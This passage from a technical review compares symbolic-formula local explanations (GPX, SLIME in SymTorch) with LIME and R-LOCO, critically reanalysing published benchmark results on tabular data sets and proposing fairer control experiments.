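| Linear, plus products with x₆ | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Formula with a comparison | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The second row is the formula ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + ¾x₆(x₃ + x₄ − x₁ − x₂). It fits well but still gives the unused variable a seventh of the slope of the used one. A search with only smooth operators, such as GPX's or SymTorch's defaults, can be expected to do about this well, although a longer formula could come closer. The formula in the third row needs a comparison operator and about 15 nodes. Its slope at x\* gives the right answer, but it also contains x₁, so a reader who only lists its variables would make the same mistake as LIME.

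The shuffling test can mislead here too, because shuffling x₁ across the whole neighbourhood changes f at the samples with x₆ ≤ 0. Changing x₁ while holding the other inputs at their values in x\* leaves f unchanged.

Amoukou and Brunel's solution, R-LOCO, looks for the regions first. It measures how much the prediction error for each data point rises when each variable is left out of the model, groups points with similar results, and gives every point its group's average. R-LOCO was right 97% of the time on the example above. On a model with products of variables, it was right 67% of the time, compared with 44% for both LIME and Shapley values. Given the true regions, R-LOCO raised its two scores to 100% and 94%, so finding the regions is the hard part. For example, the basic version can't separate the two halves of x₂·sign(x₁), because squared errors don't show direction.

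R-LOCO gives all the points in a group the same unsigned importances, so it can't replace a formula. But its groups could define the neighbourhood for fitting one. If a group lies on one side of a switch, a formula fitted to its members doesn't need a comparison, and variables that matter only on the other side needn't appear in it.

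## What experiments show about formulas against linear explanations

Local formulas mostly beat LIME in published comparisons, in one case by a factor of more than a hundred. Curvature alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large. In the two comparisons with detailed results, LIME often did worse than a constant, which almost never happens when a straight line is fitted to samples from the right neighbourhood.

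### GPX on twenty data sets

Ferreira and colleagues ran the largest test, on ten regression and ten binary classification data sets with between 4 and 100 input variables. They trained a random forest, a deep neural network and a support vector machine on 80% of each data set. They then explained each model's predictions for 100 test inputs per data set, 6,000 predictions in all. Each prediction got a GPX formula, a decision tree and a LIME explanation. According to the paper, all three explainers used the same 1,000 samples around the input.

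| Explainer | Regression error (standard deviation) | Classification agreement (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| GPX | 0.065 (0.508) | 0.899 (0.130) |
| Decision tree | 0.083 (0.329) | 0.852 (0.104) |
| LIME | 7.577 (36.913) | 0.658 (0.334) |

The regression error is the mean squared difference between the explainer's output and the model's. The paper calls it a root mean squared error, but its formula has no square root. Agreement is the share of samples on which the explainer and the model choose the same class.

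In regression, the difference between GPX and the trees wasn't statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.33). GPX had a lower average error but a larger standard deviation, so its occasional failures were probably worse. In classification, GPX beat the trees by 4.7 percentage points, which the paper reports as significant.

As described, the test scored each explainer on its own training samples. This probably helped GPX only a little, because a formula with a few constants can't memorise 1,000 samples. A decision tree without a size limit would normally make no errors on its training samples, so Ferreira and colleagues must have limited their trees or scored them on other samples. They report neither, and larger trees might have beaten GPX.

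The reported p-values, which are as small as 10⁻²⁸, also overstate the evidence. The test statistics are close to what one gets by treating the 3,000 predictions of each type as independent. But those predictions come from only 30 trained models, and explanations of the same model are likely to succeed or fail together.

Averaging the regression errors over data sets is also a problem because the targets have different units. For the King County house sales data, no explainer could match a model's price estimates in dollars with a mean squared error near 0.065. Ferreira and colleagues must have rescaled the targets, although the paper doesn't mention it. LIME's average also depends heavily on its worst cases, since its standard deviation is five times its mean. For example, LIME would have the reported mean and standard deviation if 4% of the predictions had an error of about 187 and the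 rest had none. A median would have shown how LIME did on a typical prediction.

LIME probably did not use the same samples. An unweighted linear model fitted to the 1,000 samples can't have a larger mean squared error on them than the variance of f, because predicting the mean everywhere already gives an error equal to that variance. If LIME had fitted such a model, its average error of 7.577 would mean that the average variance was at least that large. GPX would then have explained more than 99% of the variance with a search of about 2,000 trees and no tuning of constants, which seems unlikely.

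The classification scores have the same problem. Always choosing the more common of two classes guarantees an agreement of at least 0.5. If LIME had never scored below 0.5, its scores, with a mean of 0.658, could have a standard deviation of at most 0.232. The reported standard deviation is 0.334, so LIME must have done worse than a constant prediction on some of the classification problems.

The most likely reason is that the LIME library drew its own samples from across the whole data set, as it does by default, so its explanations covered a different region. A repeat of the test should include an ordinary least-squares line fitted to the same 1,000 samples as GPX. Until then, the comparison with decision trees is more informative than the one with LIME, even though the size of the trees is unknown.

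### Two shorter papers

Andersen, Lensen and colleagues (2024), in *Intepretable Local Explanations Through Genetic Programming*, tested another local explainer that evolves its explanations. They report fidelity comparable to the state of the art, with fewer variables in each explanation. This claim is much more modest than Ferreira and colleagues' result and easier to believe. If it holds up, the main advantage of evolved explanations may be shorter length rather than better fit.

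Tan and colleagues describe the method from Fong and Motani's original SLIME paper, but they ran their own benchmark instead of repeating the paper's test results.

### SymTorch's comparison of SLIME and LIME

The benchmark covers six classification and two regression data sets. For each data set, Tan and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers and picked five points at random. The networks performed reasonably well, with test accuracies from 70% to 100% and R² values of 0.79 for California house prices and 0.89 for the strength of concrete. They ran LIME with its library's default settings and scored both explanations on 500 fresh samples from the Gaussian neighbourhood that SLIME uses.

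Tan and colleagues conclude that SLIME "consistently gives much higher-fidelity local approximations than LIME". They attribute this to its ability to capture non-linear relationships.

The regression results are below. R² is kernel-weighted, so a negative value means a worse fit than a constant. The last column counts the nodes in each printed formula, written with the operators +, ×, 1/x and sin.

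| Data set and point | LIME R² | SLIME R² | Nodes in SLIME's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 1739 | −39.59 | −0.17 | 10 |
| California 4782 | −74.08 | 0.21 | 15 |
| California 4664 | −6.64 | 0.81 | 28 |
| California 77 | −30.12 | −0.07 | 13 |
| California 13014 | −31.57 | −0.18 | 17 |
| Concrete 86 | −22.94 | 0.21 | 21 |
| Concrete 237 | −13.86 | 0.62 | 21 |
| Concrete 232 | −54.81 | −0.74 | 27 |
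| Concrete 3 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 22 |
| Concrete 648 | −9.38 | 0.22 | 22 |

SLIME did better than LIME at all ten points, but worse than a constant at four of them. Its squared error averaged 88% of the constant's for the California points and 78% for the concrete points. Most of these formulas therefore describe the network poorly, even though SLIME looks much better than LIME in the paper's chart.

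SLIME's use of real data points may partly explain this. Both data sets have eight variables, so the combined weight of the 500 synthetic samples may be only about 6, as in the earlier diabetes example. That of the real neighbours is 100 for California and 41 for concrete. The search would then mostly fit the real neighbours, while the test scores the formula only on synthetic samples, giving the most weight to those closest to x\*.

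### Where SLIME did worse on classification

For classification, the paper's summary chart uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* at x\* itself. This measures the gap between the network's probabilities and the explanation's, and it is zero when they match. SLIME did better at 27 of 30 points, LIME did better at one, and they tied at two.

However, the KL divergence at x\* doesn't measure fidelity in the neighbourhood. A constant equal to f(x\*) would have a divergence of zero. SLIME also seems to have had x\* in its training samples, because the point numbers are all small enough to come from the training set and some are too large for the test set. x\* would then be its own nearest neighbour, unless the package removes it.

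The appendix gives three measures for the whole neighbourhood. One is *cross-entropy*, which heavily penalises confident wrong probabilities. SLIME had the lower cross-entropy at 24 of the 30 points and LIME at four, with two ties. Another measure is how often the explanation gives the same class as the network. The two methods tied on this at 20 points, and at 18 of those both had 100% weighted agreement with the network.

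These are the four points where LIME had the lower cross-entropy:

| Point | Cross-entropy, LIME | Cross-entropy, SLIME | Squared error in probability, LIME | Squared error in probability, SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult 184 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Adult 30797 | 1.17 | 15.94 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Adult 11317 | 1.17 | 1.69 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| German credit 230 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

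The Adult data are the census records, and the network predicts a person's income group. At point 11317, SLIME was arguably still the better explanation, because it matched the network's class on 95% of the samples by weight, while LIME matched it on only 5%. SLIME's higher cross-entropy must come from a few confident mistakes. At point 184, SLIME was clearly worse, since LIME's fit was almost perfect.

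Point 30797 is the worst result for SLIME in the benchmark. The printed formula for the probability of class 0 is

$$\frac{1}{\bigl((x_{24}+x_{38}+0.34)\,x_{33}x_{63}+1.71\bigr)\bigl(x_{21}x_{31}+0.41\bigr)+x_{10}+x_{29}+x_{49}x_{30}-0.46}$$

Most of the 108 inputs in this data set are almost certainly yes-or-no columns. If all ten columns in the formula are 0, the formula gives a probability of about 4, though a probability can't exceed 1. If x₁₀ is 1 and the rest are 0, it gives about 0.8. Fitting the log-odds instead of the probability would have prevented the impossible values.

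SLIME therefore did better at most points, but not consistently. The scores may also be very noisy for the breast cancer, German credit and Adult data, which have 30 or more variables and provide half of the classification points. If the kernel measures distance relative to each variable's spread, only one or two of the 500 test samples get much weight in these data sets.

### Sampling or linearity

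Tan and colleagues changed two things at once. SLIME uses formulas instead of LIME's linear model, and it samples near x\* instead of from the whole data set. The benchmark can't separate the two effects, but its published numbers give some indirect evidence about them.

At California point 1739, LIME's mean absolute error is 4.90 and its mean squared error is 24.30. The second figure is close to the square of the first (24.01), so nearly all the errors must be about the same size. They almost certainly have the same sign too, because otherwise LIME's predictions would have to jump by nearly ten standard deviations of price within the neighbourhood. LIME's model is therefore consistently too high or consistently too low, by about 4.9 standard deviations.

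Adding a constant to LIME's model would remove this part of the error. If all the errors have the same sign, R² after the correction is

$$R^2_{\text{shifted}} = 1-\frac{\text{MSE}-\text{MAE}^2}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(f)=\frac{\text{MSE}}{1-R^2}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and MAE the mean absolute error. For point 1739, the variance of f is 24.30/40.59, or 0.60, and the remaining error is 0.29. R² rises from −39.59 to about 0.5.

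The table repeats this for the nine regression points where LIME had a negative R².

| Point | Share of LIME's squared error that is a constant offset | LIME R² after the shift | SLIME R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| California 1739 | 99% | 0.5 | −0.17 |
| California 4782 | 96% | −2.0 | 0.21 |
| California 4664 | 96% | 0.7 | 0.81 |
| California 77 | 93% | −1.1 | −0.07 |
| California 13014 | 97% | 0.0 | −0.18 |
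| Concrete 86 | 98% | 0.4 | 0.21 |
| Concrete 237 | 98% | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| Concrete 232 | 95% | −1.7 | −0.74 |
| Concrete 648 | 90% | 0.0 | 0.22 |

At least 90% of LIME's squared error at each of these points comes from a constant offset, which is unrelated to curvature. After the shift, LIME scores higher than SLIME at four of the nine points, although rounding in the published figures makes the two concrete cases uncertain. A shift might also improve some of SLIME's scores, but its errors don't follow the same pattern, so the size of any improvement can't be determined from the published averages.

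SLIME scored above 0.5 at three points (California 4664, Concrete 3 and Concrete 237). LIME's R² is about 0.7 at all three, after a shift at two of them. The formulas' advantage at these points is at most about 0.1, and there may be none at Concrete 237.

Sampling too widely can produce this kind of offset. Suppose f = x², where x is one of eight independent standard normal variables and f ignores the other seven. The point of interest is x = 3, and the neighbourhood has a standard deviation of 0.1. A line fitted to samples from the whole data set with LIME's default kernel width, which is 2.12 for eight variables, predicts 5.4 at x = 3, where f is 9. Its R² in the neighbourhood is about −36, and a constant offset accounts for 99% of its squared error there.

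A line fitted to samples from the neighbourhood itself has an R² of 0.999. Both surrogates are straight lines for the same model at the same point, and only the sampling differs. (The example leaves out LIME's division of variables into ranges.)

LIME has a further disadvantage on the California data because it draws each variable independently. Many combinations of latitude and longitude then fall in the Pacific or in Nevada, where the network had no training data and may predict extreme prices. A mistake in the scoring code could also have caused the offsets. The paper doesn't explain how the benchmark applied LIME's model, which by default works on ranges of values, to the test samples. The code that Tan and colleagues link to should settle this.

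Tan, Tian and Li (2023) (a different Tan) also point to sampling, reporting that LIME's non-local sampling gives poor local fidelity. They obtained higher fidelity by sampling locally with GLIME, their framework that extends LIME.

The benchmark does not include a least-squares line with a constant term as a control. The line would be fitted to the same real and synthetic points as SLIME, with the same weights, and scored on the same 500 fresh samples. Fitting it takes a fraction of a second. Comparing SLIME with this line would show the benefit of formulas, and comparing the line with LIME would show the benefit of local sampling.

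Such a line might fit very well, because the benchmark networks use *rectified linear units*, which pass positive values through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The regression networks therefore consist entirely of linear pieces. If a neighbourhood lies within one piece, a line fits the network perfectly and no formula can do better. SLIME's neighbourhoods probably cross several pieces, and finding out how much the slope changes between them requires measurement.

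A fuller experiment would also include a constant, a decision tree of limited size and a linear model with squares and products of the variables. The last can represent curvature and pairwise interactions without an evolutionary search, so if it matched SLIME, there would be little reason to run PySR for several hundred iterations. Testing all the surrogates at several neighbourhood widths would show the width at which each stops being adequate. If the arguments about curvature are right, formulas should have the largest advantage in the wider neighbourhoods.

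### Accuracy and readability in the published formulas

SymTorch's documentation claims that SLIME's surrogate is no less interpretable than LIME's linear model. The formulas in the benchmark don't support this.

The easiest one to read is the formula for California point 1739:

$$-0.36\,x_2+1.43\,\frac{x_0}{x_5}$$

As before, x₀ is median income and x₅ is the number of people per household, and x₂ is the average number of rooms. The formula's price therefore rises with income per person and falls with the number of rooms. This relationship fits in a sentence, and a list of coefficients can't express the ratio of income to household size. But the formula's R² is −0.17, so it predicts the network's outputs there less accurately than their average does.

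The most accurate California formula, for point 4664, has 28 nodes and uses five of the eight variables. It also contains the term that goes to infinity for very rich districts. To find the effect of income, a reader has to combine two terms, one of which depends on latitude and longitude.

Longer formulas aren't necessarily more accurate either. The formula for Concrete 232 has 27 nodes and the lowest R² of the ten regression points, −0.74. Across all ten, the correlation between length and R² is only about 0.26. Some neighbourhoods are harder to describe than others, so a proper test of the trade-off would compare short and long formulas for the same point, but Tan and colleagues print only one formula per point.

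The formulas for German credit and Adult use between seven and ten variables each. A LIME explanation with ten coefficients at least gives each variable one sign and one size. In most of these formulas, the effect of one variable depends on several others. For one credit applicant, the printed probability of class 0 is

$$0.96-0.07\bigl(x_8+(x_{53}+x_{47})(x_{51}+x_{35}+x_{33})\bigr)(x_{15}+x_{28})-0.20\,x_{15}x_{50}$$

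This formula is much easier to read if all the variables are yes-or-no columns, as the coding suggests. Unless x₁₅ or x₂₈ is 1, every product is then zero and the probability is 0.96. The probability falls only if the applicant belongs to one of these two categories and also to certain others. A linear model can't represent a condition like this. The paper omits the column names, which readers need to use the rule.

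GPX's printed formulas are much shorter, with five to seven nodes. Ferreira and colleagues don't report how well these formulas fit, and their tables of average fidelity don't include formula size, so readers can't tell whether the accurate formulas were also the short ones. Andersen and colleagues found fewer variables per explanation, which is encouraging, but readability depends on more than the number of variables.

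A more useful report would give the error of the best formula with at most 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes at each point, alongside the errors of a constant and the local line. It should show most readers the line if a 20-node formula raises R² from 0.70 to just 0.75, but the search was clearly worth running if a five-node formula reaches 0.95. PySR already produces these formulas, so the only extra work is scoring them on fresh samples.

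### Replications and other kinds of data

No one appears to have independently replicated GPX or SLIME. Tan and colleagues wrote their own implementation of SLIME, which is a useful check that the method works when others implement it. But they chose their own data and settings, so their results can't confirm the original ones.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues showed why replication is needed when they repeated the tests of SLICE, the stabilised LIME for images, and could not reproduce its claimed fidelity. They also added a second measure of fidelity to make the comparison fairer. Conclusions about GPX and SLIME could depend just as much on the choice of measure, as the KL divergence at x\* already suggests.

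The GPX and SLIME papers use different black-box models, neighbourhoods and scores, so it isn't yet possible to say which method is better. A direct comparison would be fairly easy, because both papers use the California, concrete and Pima diabetes data. GPX samples only synthetic points and SLIME adds real ones, so running both with the same search engine would show whether the real points help.

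All the data sets in the GPX and SymTorch comparisons are tables of numbers and categories. The closest to another kind of data is Hill-Valley, whose 100 columns are successive points on a curve, but Ferreira and colleagues, who used it, don't discuss its results separately. Khorshidi and colleagues evolved formulas for text and images, but those formulas cover all inputs at once. They therefore provide no evidence about whether a local formula explains the classification of one sentence or picture better than LIME does.
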